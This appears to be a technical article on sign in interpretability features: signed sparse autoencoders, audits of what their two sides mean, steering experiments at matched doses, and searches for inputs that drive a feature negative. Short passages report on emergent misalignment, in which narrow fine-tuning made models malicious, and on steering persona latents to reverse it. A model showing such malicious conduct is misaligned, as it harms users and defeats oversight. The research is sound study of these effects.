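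Its clearest advantage is in removing spurious correlations, where it came first in all eight settings. In one version of this task, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it partly learns to detect gender. The experimenter then switches off the latents for gender and checks whether the classifier improves on balanced data. A latent that represents both genders would make this easier. But Wieciech and colleagues chose not to use this kind of score because a 2026 audit had raised doubts about its reliability.

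Zhu and colleagues steered models by holding a latent at a constant value. They measured safety with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3 and lowered the exam score from 77.3 to 75.9. With TopK, the safety score was 78.2 and the exam score 75.2. AbsTopK beat both other SAEs on both measures in all four settings. Steering with a difference of class means, which requires labelled examples, gave a slightly higher safety score than AbsTopK in three of the four. This suggests that AbsTopK finds useful directions, but a direction can be useful for steering even if no text lies on its negative side.

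### A dictionary with a dead zone

The Sign-Aware Gated SAE of Wieciech and colleagues replaces the fixed number k with thresholds that it learns for each latent. It computes a gate value π = αt + β, where t is the latent's signed reading and α is positive. The latent is positive if π is above the upper threshold, negative if π is below the lower one, and zero in the "dead zone" between them.

The thresholds determine only whether the latent is active, and the SAE doesn't subtract them from the latent's value. If both thresholds are 3 units from zero and the other settings leave t unchanged, readings of 5, 2 and −4 give 5, 0 and −4. A two-sided version of the ReLU rule with λ = 3 would instead give 2, 0 and −1.

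In the trained SAEs, the median dead zone was between 6.7 and 11.7 standard deviations wide, depending on where in the model the SAE was trained. If the zone is centred on the average, a negative value means that the reading is at least 3 to 6 standard deviations below average. The dead zone therefore works much like the threshold τ in a count of negative readings.

A dictionary can be smaller if one latent can represent two opposite features, one with each sign. Suppose a non-negative SAE needs H latents and a fraction p of the features come in exactly opposite pairs. A signed SAE then needs H(1 − p/2) latents, or half as many if every feature has an opposite. Wieciech and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, using a middle layer's attention and MLP outputs and the residual stream. They compared a signed SAE with 16,384 latents to a non-negative Gated SAE with 32,768, each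 with about 64 latents active per token.

The table gives the signed SAE's R² (the share of the activations' variance that an SAE reconstructs) and its share of latents that never activate, each minus the Gated SAE's value. The last two columns give coverage for the signed SAE and for an AbsTopK SAE of the same width. Coverage is the share of latents that activate positively on at least 32 held-out tokens and negatively on at least 32.

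| Model and site | Change in R² | Change in inactive share | Coverage, Sign-Aware | Coverage, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP | +0.016 | −0.735 | 0.283 | 1.000 |
| Pythia, attention | −0.008 | −0.349 | 0.141 | 0.902 |
| Pythia, residual stream | +0.0005 | −0.543 | 0.481 | 1.000 |
| SmolLM3, MLP | +0.022 | −0.820 | 0.767 | 1.000 |
| SmolLM3, attention | −0.007 | −0.622 | 0.322 | 1.000 |
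| SmolLM3, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.413 | 0.082 | 1.000 |

Despite its smaller dictionary, the signed SAE reconstructs activations about as well as the Gated SAE, but this doesn't show that features come in pairs. At Pythia's MLP output, 73.7% of the Gated SAE's latents never activated, which left about 8,600 in use. The signed SAE had about 16,350 in use, so part of its advantage may come from keeping more latents active.

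### What coverage measures

Across both dictionary sizes, the Sign-Aware SAE's coverage ranged from 0.039 to 0.767. The lowest value came from a full-width SAE in SmolLM3's residual stream whose training went wrong. Its R² was about zero, so it reconstructed activations no better than a constant would. Among the SAEs that worked, the lowest coverage was 0.077.

The share of latents with enough activations of both signs depends heavily on the type of SAE. In SmolLM3's residual stream, it was 8% for the half-width Sign-Aware SAE and 100% for the AbsTopK SAE, although both were trained on the same activations. This is probably because AbsTopK must pick 64 latents on every token, even if some of their readings are small, whereas the Sign-Aware SAE's dead zone excludes small readings. Estimates of how many of a model's features are two-sided therefore depend as much on the SAE as on the model.

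Wieciech and colleagues describe coverage as a measure of how fully the SAE uses its capacity, and say that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of true opposites. Coverage can overstate that share if one latent holds two unrelated features, and understate it if the SAE fails to merge a real pair or if one member of a pair is too rare to reach 32 activations. If the held-out tokens were the 1.6 million in the test set, 32 activations would be one token in 50,000.

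Many latents that pass this test still favour one sign. At SmolLM3's MLP output, 77% of the half-width latents had enough activations of both signs, but only 28% met a stricter standard of balance between them. So about half of the latents there favour one sign but still take the other on ordinary text, which is direct evidence that a lopsided feature's negative side isn't always empty.

Unrelated features can share a latent because of the geometry of the training problem. Suppose two features never occur together and have unit directions v and w, with cosine similarity c ≤ 0. The best single direction for both is parallel to v − w, and it loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of each feature's squared length. The loss is zero when v and w are exactly opposite, 10% when c = −0.8, and half when they are perpendicular. Training therefore favours pairs that the model already places opposite each other,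 whatever they mean, and may also produce pairs that fit less well when latents are scarce.

### Whether the two sides are opposites

Wieciech and colleagues ran a blinded audit to find out what the two sides of a latent mean. They sampled 25 two-sided latents from each of the six half-width SAEs, 150 in all. For each side of each latent, they collected the eight passages with the strongest activations and four chosen at random from the rest, and marked the token where the latent was active. They removed the labels and activation values, then gave the passages to two language model judges. Each judge described the two sides and then classified them as opposites, related but not opposite, unrelated, or unclear.

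The judges also received comparison items, including 30 random pairings of sides from different latents, 30 AbsTopK latents, and 30 pairs of Gated SAE latents with nearly opposite directions.

The judges agreed that the two sides were opposites for 2 of the 135 Sign-Aware latents on which they reached a consensus, or 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 4.7%. The rate for random pairings was 0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. One of the exceptions had concrete, countable plural nouns on one side and abstract ones on the other. The most common verdict was that the sides were unrelated:

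| Items | Share judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Sign-Aware latents | 64% |
| Random pairings | 65% |
| AbsTopK latents | 59% |
| Near-opposite Gated pairs | 63% |

The judges were imperfect. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.50, where 1 is perfect. When both sets of passages came from the same side of a latent, the judges called the sets related only 75% of the time. Both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of the latents. But these problems don't explain why so few oppositions turned up. Both judges recognised all four clear pairs of opposites among the test items, and even if only the interpretable 36% of latents could have shown an opposition, the two cases found would be about 4% of them. The audit didn't use human judges, who might notice subtler contrasts.

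The result is compatible with the man/woman latent. If 1.5% of the latents in a dictionary of 16,384 had opposite sides, there would be about 250 of them, and someone who started with a familiar pair of opposites could well find one. Zhu and colleagues started with two opposite words and looked for a latent that separates them, while the audit started with latents and looked for opposites. A model could represent most familiar opposites along shared directions while using most shared directions for other things.

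The audit does count against the broader claim that AbsTopK performs better because its latents capture opposite concepts. If the two sides of its latents are usually unrelated, saving space is a simpler explanation. But the audit included only 30 AbsTopK latents, so even if none of them had opposite sides, the true rate could be as high as 10%. The latents also came from different models than those Zhu and colleagues used. A larger blinded audit of the SAE that contains the man/woman latent would help test the claim, especially if researchers also listed common antonym pairs and measured how often a single latent separates the two words.

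A latent's two sides can have opposite effects on the model's output even when the texts that activate them look unrelated. The judges saw only the texts, so they could not take these effects into account.

### Opposite latents that are often active

Non-negative SAEs can also reveal directions that a network uses in both signs, because they may learn one latent for each sign. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They paired each latent with every other latent, multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions, and took the largest product as the latent's antipodality score. If both similarities are −0.95 for the pair with the largest product, the score is 0.90.

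Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens had scores above 0.9, and the score rose with how often a latent was active. This makes sense if an SAE has a limited number of latents, because a second latent for the opposite direction is then useful only if that direction often occurs in text. The lack of a second latent is therefore some evidence that the opposite direction is rare, but not that it never occurs.

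These pairs reflect something in the model, not just a quirk of SAE training. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents had no such effect.

Some pairs track a quantity, such as how uncertain the model is about the next token. Other dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or document. Distances are never negative, so a latent for short distances and another for long ones probably share a line whose zero is at some intermediate distance. The sign then shows whether the distance is above or below that point.

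Other pairs seem to change their meaning from one text to another. In one passage, the two latents of a pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, they separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each latent and asked a language model to judge which latent's example passages the continuation resembled. The judge rated 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71% when they came from other texts.

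An audit that mixes passages from many documents would probably classify such a pair as unrelated, even if the two sides have a consistent role within each document. This could account for some of Wieciech and colleagues' "unrelated" verdicts. It is hard to say how many, since Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and most latents aren't dense.

### Reading the sign of a neuron

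Researchers can record both signs without training an SAE by using gated neurons, which can add their output vectors to the residual stream or subtract them. A neuron with an activation of zero does neither, so zero is a natural reference point, although the neuron's typical activation may not be zero.

Researchers have often preferred SAEs because they expected a computation to involve too many neurons to follow. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by having it choose the verb, such as "is" or "are", that matches a subject. They scored each neuron's contribution, kept the highest-scoring ones, and fixed everything else at its average. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and fixing only those neurons at their averages removed nearly all of it. Using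 SAE latents instead of neurons gave no better results.

Each neuron's score takes the sign of its activation into account. When there is no contrasting sentence, the score is the neuron's activation multiplied by the rate at which the preference for the correct verb changes with that activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of −2, and raising it by one unit would lower the preference by 0.5. Its score is then +1, because its negative activation raises the preference for the correct verb. A description based only on the texts that make this neuron most positive would miss its role here. A neuron with both positive and negative activations needs a description for each sign. However, the task covers just four sentence patterns, and a small set of important neurons could still be hard to interpret.

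### Telling the three cases apart

The negative side of a feature may be empty, hold an opposite concept, or hold an unrelated feature. The methods differ in which of these cases they can distinguish.

| Method | Empty | Opposite concept | Unrelated feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for an opposite latent in a non-negative SAE | None | Found, if common enough | Found, if common enough |
| Count activations of each sign | Few or no negative ones | Negative ones occur | Negative ones occur |
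| Compare two words with opposite meanings | Neither is negative | One is negative | Neither is negative |
| Read texts from both sides | No theme on the negative side | Two opposed themes | Two unrelated themes |

Only reading the texts can separate all three, and even that is difficult. The man/woman latent and the two exceptions in the audit are the best examples of opposites, and the pair that tracks uncertainty is similar. Unrelated features may be the most common case among two-sided latents, but the audit can't confirm this because the judges couldn't make sense of at least one side of most latents. Many of the "unrelated" verdicts may therefore concern a side with no real theme.

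Many latents may have an empty side. In SmolLM3's residual stream, about 90% of the half-width Sign-Aware latents that were ever active had too few activations of at least one sign. But some of those sides could hold rare features, since a feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would produce only about 16 activations in 1.6 million tokens, which is also too few.

When a few negative readings turn up, one can add up the interference from the other active latents to see whether it explains them. Suppose a feature has a reading of −4 on a token where two other latents are active, one with a value of 10 and an overlap of −0.3, the other with a value of 5 and an overlap of −0.2. They contribute −3 and −1, which accounts for the whole reading, so there is no need to suppose that the negative side means anything. If they contributed only −1 in total, the remaining −3 would have to come from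 something the dictionary doesn't capture, and the text around that token would be a good place to look for it.

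## What happens when a feature is pushed negative

Researchers can learn how a network uses a feature's negative values by steering the feature negative and observing how the network's output changes. Reading texts that make the feature negative doesn't show this, and for many features nobody has such texts. Steering can be used whether or not any text could produce the negative value.

### Removing a feature and reversing it

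The feature direction u has length one, so adding αu to an activation changes its signed reading by α. A researcher can set the reading to any target t by adding (t − r)u, where r is the reading before the change. A full test starts at the highest reading that ordinary text produces, lowers it in steps through zero to the negative of that value, and plots the network's output at each step.

Lowering a feature's positive reading to zero removes the feature, and lowering the reading below zero reverses it. Many experiments subtract the same amount at every token, which removes the feature at some tokens and reverses it at others. The table shows made-up readings of a chess feature on four tokens, before and after subtracting 6u.

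| Token | Before | After | What the subtraction does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "castled" | 9 | 3 | Weakens the feature |
| "knight" | 6 | 0 | Removes it |
| "won" | 2 | −4 | Removes it, then reverses it |
| "the" | 0 | −6 | Reverses it |

A one-sided feature has readings near zero on most tokens, so subtracting a constant makes most of them negative. If subtracting from a chess feature stops the model from writing about chess, the cause could be removing the positive reading at "knight" or pushing the reading at "the" below zero. Running the model again with only the positive readings changed, each set to zero, would show how much effect removal has by itself.

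A large edit can disturb the network whatever its sign, so the comparison needs to control for size. On tokens without the feature, one can raise the reading from 0 to 8 or lower it from 0 to −8. On tokens with a reading of 8, one can lower it to 0. All three edits move the activation equally far, so size can't explain any differences between their effects.

Suppose the plotted output is the log-odds that the next word names a chess piece. If later layers respond in proportion to the reading, the curve is a straight line, and reversal makes chess pieces less likely than in neutral text. If later layers use only ReLU(r), the curve is flat below zero. It could also be flat if the negative side holds an unrelated feature, because that feature would change the odds of words unrelated to chess. Measuring the change in the whole next-word distribution and reading some of the steered model's text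 would help tell these two cases apart.

### Why a ReLU can hide how negative a feature is

Anything that depends only on ReLU(r) is the same whether the reading r is −1 or −50, because ReLU maps both to 0. *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (Li, Zhang and Malik, 2019) uses this property to construct very different images that an image classifier treats as almost identical.

A ReLU layer computes ReLU(Wx + b) from an input x, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. Two inputs give the same output if the same units are positive for both, with the same values, because ReLU sets all other units to zero. If x has d dimensions and N of the units are positive, with N smaller than d, the inputs that give the same output as x lie in a space of at least d − N dimensions. For a layer of 256 units that reads an image of 784 pixels, that space has at least 528 dimensions.

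Li and colleagues found colliding images by making one inactive unit as negative as possible while keeping the active units nearly constant and the other inactive units near zero. They did this for five units in a network that recognises handwritten digits, with an image of a 7 as the target. In one experiment, they started from a different image and produced five images that don't look like a 7. The network classified all 2,000 random mixtures of these five as a 7, with a confidence of 1.0. They got similar results with photographs and the much larger network VGG-16. They note that the argument also holds approximately for activation functions that level off instead of becoming exactly flat.

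A flat curve below zero could therefore mean that a ReLU has discarded the negative values. But in a transformer, negative readings can still have an effect, because a neuron usually adds up several features before applying its activation function. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(r + s − 1), where s is the reading of another feature. The table shows its output for two values of s.

| Reading r | Output when s = 0 | Output when s = 3 |
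|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −50 | 0 | 0 |

A negative reading suppresses this neuron's response when the other feature is present and otherwise has no effect on it. Below −2, making r more negative has no further effect. A researcher who steered only on prompts without the other feature would wrongly conclude that negative readings never affect the neuron.

The residual stream also carries the reading to later layers, where some neurons may respond to −r instead of r, and gated neurons can respond to both signs.

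### What to compare the effect with

A large enough edit in any direction will change what a model writes, so a steering experiment needs edits of the same size in random directions as a control. But these may be a poor match because they can change the length of the activation by a different amount. Most transformers rescale an activation to a standard size before a layer processes it, so lengthening it in one direction weakens its components in the other directions.

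Suppose an activation has length 100 and its projection on u, measured from the origin, is 20. Adding 40u gives a length of

√(100² + 2·20·40 + 40²) ≈ 115,

while subtracting 40u leaves the length at exactly 100. After rescaling, the positive edit has weakened all the other features by 13% and the negative edit hasn't weakened them at all. A difference between the two signs could come from this alone. Most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the activation, so an edit of size 40 along one of them gives a length of about 108 with either sign, which matches neither case. A fairer control is a random direction on which the activation also has a projection of 20.

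Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, used another kind of control. They shuffled the labels on their training examples and took the difference between the mean activations of the shuffled groups. The resulting direction has nothing to do with the concept but, unlike a purely random direction, still reflects how activations usually vary.

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Gemma 2, and measured side effects, including those on fluency, performance on exam questions, and safety. Stronger effects on the target concept generally came with stronger side effects. No activation-steering method made the model express the concept more strongly than a good prompt did without also causing more side effects.

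One of their summary scores includes side effects. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gives 0, so a negative dose does not score well by removing a concept if it also turns the text into gibberish. Researchers should report side effects separately for each sign, since one sign may do much more damage than the other.

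The damage also limits how far below zero a test can usefully push a feature. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, measured how well Gemma 2 2B predicted web text under four steering methods. For all four, its predictions got markedly worse from a steering scale of around 40, and above 150 the model wrote nonsense.

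Several prompts are necessary because steering can have opposite effects on different ones. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B towards 36 behaviours, using multiple-choice questions. Steering worked on average, but it made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and was smaller when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction.

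If a direction changes a behaviour the wrong way on a third of prompts, a researcher who tests one prompt has a one in three chance of getting the sign wrong. Taking the majority result from five independent prompts lowers this to 21%, and from 25 prompts to about 4%. If the change goes the wrong way on half of prompts, testing more doesn't help, because the direction has no consistent effect on the behaviour.

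### Steering latents that take both signs

Wieciech and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about signed effects. They steered the latents whose texts they had audited, setting each to seven values, from strongly negative to strongly positive for that latent, on twelve held-out passages where it was active. They then recorded how each edit changed the log-probability of every possible next token, and compared the most positive edit with the most negative one.

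Their sign-consistency score is the correlation between these two sets of changes, multiplied by −1. The score is 1 if the negative edit lowers the probability of every token that the positive edit raises, by a proportional amount, and −1 if both edits change the probabilities in the same way.

| Edit | Average score, by model and site |
|---|---|
| Sign-Aware latents, Pythia-1B | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| Sign-Aware latents, SmolLM3-3B | 0.52 to 0.80 |
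| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Random directions, same size | −0.49 to −0.35 |
| Near-opposite pairs of Gated latents | −0.71 to −0.38 |

If the two edits have equally large effects, a score of s means that a fraction (1 + s)/2 of the variance in the effects reverses with the sign of the edit, while the rest is the same for both signs. The score averaged 0.83 over all the Sign-Aware latents, so over 90% of the variance reversed. For random directions, only about a quarter to a third did, and most of the effect was the same for both signs, which Wieciech and colleagues describe as mere degradation.

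The two signs mostly have opposite effects, although the blinded audit found that their texts are rarely opposites. This would happen if later layers responded to a latent in proportion to its value. A high score therefore shows that the network uses the sign, but it doesn't show that the negative side represents an opposite concept.

It also doesn't distinguish reversing a latent from removing it. Suppose a latent has a natural value of 5 on some passage, and the extreme edits set it to 8 and −8. The positive edit adds 3 and the negative edit subtracts 13, but the first 5 of that 13 only bring the latent to zero. Even if the network ignored negative values, the two edits could still have opposite effects, because one strengthens the latent and the other removes it.

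Wieciech and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how steadily the response increased across the seven doses. τ is the share of pairs of doses whose responses are in the expected order minus the share in the wrong order. Average τ ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, depending on the model and site. Suppose three doses were positive, and the response to the other four was flat apart from noise. Of the 21 pairs, 15 would be in the expected order and the other six would cancel out on average, giving a τ of about 0.71. An average near 0.99 therefore rules out a flat response below zero for most latents, but an average near 0.75 is only weak evidence against one.

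Wieciech and colleagues conclude that a Gated pair doesn't implement a single axis. This is puzzling, because if two latents had exactly opposite directions, raising one would be the same edit as lowering the other, and the pair should behave like a single signed latent. The directions may not have been close enough to opposite, or the doses and passages may have differed between the two latents.

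All the Sign-Aware latents in this experiment took both positive and negative values on ordinary text, and the negative doses were within their usual range. Later layers had therefore received such values in training. Repeating the experiment on one-sided latents, with negative doses as large as their usual positive values, would show whether the response continues below zero when nothing in training required it to.

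### Features that steer better in one direction

Some features have much stronger effects when raised than when lowered. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported this asymmetry in versions of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one narrow topic can make it malicious on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI used an SAE with 2 million latents to find the 1,000 whose activation fell most after such fine-tuning. OpenAI then steered with each latent at every token, at a fixed strength of 0.4 times the median activation length.

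Raising some of these latents in the misaligned models restored good behaviour. The strongest one reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in every misaligned model. But lowering many of the latents that were best at restoring good behaviour had only a limited effect in making the original model misaligned. Latents for misaligned personas could both cause misalignment and reverse it. OpenAI suggests that the persona latents drive misalignment, while the others protect against it.

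A toy model shows how this could happen. Let p be the strength of a misaligned persona and h the strength of the helpful assistant feature. Suppose misalignment is either ReLU(p − h) or ReLU(p − ReLU(h)). In the second version, a negative h has the same effect on later layers as h = 0.

| Model and edit | p | h | ReLU(p − h) | ReLU(p − ReLU(h)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no edit | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
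| Fine-tuned, h raised by 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, no edit | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, h removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, h lowered by 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In both versions, raising h restores good behaviour and removing it from the original model does no harm. They differ only in what happens when h is reversed. OpenAI's result fits the second version better, but a single strength for each sign isn't enough to decide between them. The reading could have fallen too little to have an effect, or the true relationship could be more complicated. Measuring misalignment at several values of h and reporting the readings would help.

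A negative edit can also have effects the researcher isn't looking for. The latent that worked best, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is most active at the start of the assistant's replies. GPT-5 compared answers produced with this latent lowered and raised, and described the first as "creative, abstract, and whimsical" and the second as clear, practical advice. So lowering the latent may well have changed the model's style, even though it did little to make the model misaligned. Some of the contrast could come from raising the latent, since the comparison didn't include unsteered answers.

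The opposite asymmetry also occurs. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks and calculated a preference score for each task from the model's choices. They trained a linear probe to predict the scores from activations, and its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the scores of new tasks. They then used the probe's direction to steer the model's choices on 150 pairs of tasks, each presented in both orders.

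Adding the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other made the model choose the raised task about 99% of the time. The edits were only 6% as long as an average activation, and edits of the same size in a random direction had no effect. But this design can't show whether adding the direction affects the choice more or less than subtracting it, because every edit does both. The curve has to be symmetric, since a model that chooses the raised task 99% of the time chooses the lowered one 1% of the time.

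When the model chose between two harmless tasks, lowering the feature enough on one task made the model always choose the other, while raising it gave that task only a small boost. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the feature is near saturation because the model already values most such tasks highly. The choice rate itself had room to rise. The model chooses one task from each pair, so without steering the rate averages 50% across the two positions, and raising a task could have increased it to 100%.

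This feature doesn't appear to be one-sided, since the probe gives harmful tasks much lower scores than harmless ones. Lowering a harmless task's score therefore probably moves it towards values that are common in the network, so a strong response to lowering is unsurprising. If saturation is the right explanation, raising should work better on tasks that start with low scores.

The effect of an edit therefore seems to depend as much on where the feature starts as on the edit's sign. OpenAI raised its latents in models where fine-tuning had suppressed them, and Gilg and colleagues lowered a preference that was already high. In both cases, moving the feature away from the end of its range where it started had the stronger effect. A comparison of positive and negative edits should include starting points at both ends of the range.

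The effect of a direction can also depend on the role the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues found that raising the preference direction made an evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the default assistant was. Their steering results come from one model, and the same approach didn't produce a comparable effect in Qwen 3.5 122B.

### Whether the choice of features explains the asymmetry

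Researchers often choose features for their effect in one direction and then test the other, and this selection alone can create an asymmetry. Suppose that 5% of latents strongly restore alignment when raised, 5% strongly cause misalignment when lowered, and the two properties are independent. Of the ten latents that best restore alignment, an average of 0.5 would also strongly cause misalignment when lowered. Choosing the ten that best cause misalignment when lowered would produce the opposite pattern.

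OpenAI's comparison is open to this objection because OpenAI highlighted the latents that were best at restoring alignment. The persona latents are some evidence against the objection. If OpenAI selected them for their ability to cause misalignment, then by the same reasoning few of them should reduce misalignment when lowered, but they did. A cleaner test would choose latents without looking at steering results, for example at random from the 1,000, and then measure the effect of steering each one in both directions.

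The term "negative feature" can cause a related confusion. Soo and colleagues build steering vectors from SAE latents by averaging each latent over examples of a desired behaviour and subtracting its average over undesired examples. They drop latents that are active on more than 1% of tokens and those that respond most to the marker at the start of a text. They then keep the most positive and the most negative differences, choosing how many of each to keep.

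As with the corrigibility vector that Mayne and colleagues studied, a negative difference means only that the latent is more active on the undesired examples, not that it is ever negative itself. When such a latent is at 0 in a prompt, steering against it can only push it negative. If such latents steer less well than those with positive differences, that doesn't show that a given feature has a weaker effect when negative, because the two groups contain different latents.

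Latents with negative differences may steer less well for two reasons. First, the undesired examples may have little in common. If the goal is to make a model write about weddings, they may share little except that they aren't about weddings, so the latents that respond to them may represent general properties of text. The filter for frequent latents would remove many of these and perhaps leave only weak or accidental ones. Second, the steering vector has a fixed length, so including latents with negative differences reduces the contribution of the others. For instance, if a vector of length 1 combines two perpendicular directions equally, its component along each is 0.71 instead of 1.

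Swapping the desired and undesired examples would test this explanation, because every latent with a negative difference would then have a positive one. If those latents still steered weakly, the cause would be the latents themselves. If they steered strongly towards the other behaviour, the direction of steering would matter, and individual latents would be worth testing at matched positive and negative doses.

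### Searching for directions by their effects

All these experiments start with a known feature. But a direction may have a strong effect even if it is never active in the available data, and an SAE is unlikely to find it because learning it wouldn't improve the reconstruction of any activation. Deep causal transcoding instead searches for directions by their effects. It requires no labels, and the prompts it runs the model on don't need to activate the directions.

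The method uses two layers that are far apart, because the effects of unimportant directions tend to fade over many layers. For a steering vector θ added at the earlier layer, let Δ(θ) be the resulting change in the activations at the later layer, averaged over prompts and token positions. The method approximates this change as

Δ(θ) ≈ g(v₁ · θ)w₁ + g(v₂ · θ)w₂ + … + g(vₘ · θ)wₘ,

where each vₖ is a direction to steer along, wₖ is the change that it causes later, and g is a simple function. Sampling random values of θ would be inefficient, since in a space with many dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to every vₖ. The method instead fits the approximation to the derivatives of Δ at θ = 0, which describe how the later layer responds to small changes in every direction.

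The choice of g determines what the approximation can represent about the sign of v · θ. The table shows how much g changes when v · θ goes from 0 to 2 or from 0 to −2.

| Function g(x) | Change at 2 | Change at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, x | 2 | −2 |
| Quadratic, x² | 4 | 4 |
| Exponential, eˣ | 6.4 | −0.9 |

If g is linear, v and −v have exactly opposite effects, and if g is quadratic, they have the same effect. In both cases the sign of v is arbitrary. An exponential g allows one sign to have a much stronger effect than the other, but using it means assuming this asymmetry for every direction. Testing whether the network has the same asymmetry requires steering with both v and −v.

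For a feature that is never negative on ordinary text, one could check whether any vₖ points close to −u. If any did, the network would respond strongly to negative values of the feature, and the dose-response test could show what that response is. Finding none would be weaker evidence that there is no such response. Suppose a later layer computes ReLU(−r − 5), which stays at zero until the reading r falls below −5. All its derivatives at r = 0 are zero, so a fit based on them would miss this response, while a test that lowered the reading to −8 would find it.

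## How to search for text that makes a feature negative

Steering doesn't show whether any text makes a feature negative. A researcher can look for such text by running the unmodified network on candidate token sequences, keeping those with the lowest readings, changing them slightly and repeating. Researchers have mostly used algorithms of this kind to raise a feature's activation, but flipping the sign of the objective makes them search for negative readings.

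### What to minimise

The simplest objective is to minimize the signed reading r(x) over all sequences x of n tokens. Many experiments use only ten or twenty tokens. In a left-to-right model, one can also record the reading at every position and end the text where it is lowest.

The result is usually gibberish, because very few token sequences are ordinary text. To favour more natural text, one can instead minimise

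r(x) + λH(x),

where H(x) is the text's cross-entropy. This is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. Suppose one text has a reading of −12 and a cross-entropy of 9, and another has a reading of −7 and a cross-entropy of 4. With λ = 0.5 the totals are −7.5 and −5, so the search prefers the first. With λ = 2 they are 6 and 1, so it prefers the second.

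A test of whether any text can make the feature negative doesn't need the penalty on gibberish, because gibberish counts as text. The penalty is useful for finding out whether people might make the feature negative by accident.

The search has to use the reading before any activation function, because a ReLU turns every negative reading into zero and so hides which of two texts has the lower one. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, a 2024 Alignment Forum post, reports dot products between the residual stream and a latent's direction, without the SAE's bias. These keep their sign, but they are measured from the origin, not the zero point. Subtracting the zero point's projection doesn't change which text has the lowest reading, but it can change whether that reading is negative.

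### Why gradient descent doesn't work on tokens

Gradient descent improves an input in many small steps. This works for images because a pixel can get slightly darker, but it doesn't work directly on text because a token can't change gradually into another token. The search can instead gradually change the tokens' embeddings, which are the vectors that the lookup table assigns to them, but it then usually ends at a vector that doesn't belong to any token.

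Replacing that vector with the nearest token's embedding can lose everything the search gained. Suppose embeddings have one dimension, the only tokens are at 1 and 3, and the reading at embedding e is 10(e − 2)² − 6. Gradient descent finds the minimum of −6 at e = 2, but the reading at both tokens is 4. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) note in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that this step had produced low activations in earlier work. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) gives the mismatch between continuous optimisation and discrete tokens as one cause.

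Optimising embeddings is still a useful preliminary test because it takes little compute. Every token sequence is also a sequence of embeddings, so the lowest reading over all embeddings is at least as low as the lowest over token sequences of the same length. If gradient descent from many starting points never gets below −τ, a search over tokens will probably fail too, although gradient descent may have missed the lowest point. If it reaches −20, that shows only that the early layers can produce such a reading from some vectors, which may have far larger norms than any token's embedding. Restricting each vector to a weighted average of real embeddings makes the test stricter, but doesn't turn the result into text.

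### Searches without gradients

The simplest search is to scan a corpus and record a latent's lowest reading, the corpus minimum, which any other method should beat. One pass can do this for every latent in a dictionary, so it takes little compute per latent. Searches that optimise text have to start again for each latent. At 80 seconds per latent, a typical time for recent methods on one GPU, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would take about 15 days.

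One can also try every token in the vocabulary after the same short, neutral text. This will find any token that makes the feature negative by itself in that context. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and nine tokens of neutral text, the search processes about 2.6 million tokens, which is small for a corpus scan. One could then try all 250,000 ordered pairs of the 500 tokens with the lowest readings.

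Random sequences are a poor way to find extreme readings but a good baseline. Thompson and colleagues ran 1,024 prompts of random tokens to find the mean and standard deviation of the readings along each direction they studied. If such readings were normally distributed, the lowest of 1,024 would be about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean on average. Reaching 7.5 would take about 30 trillion prompts. (Thompson and colleagues give one trillion, which is enough for about 7.)

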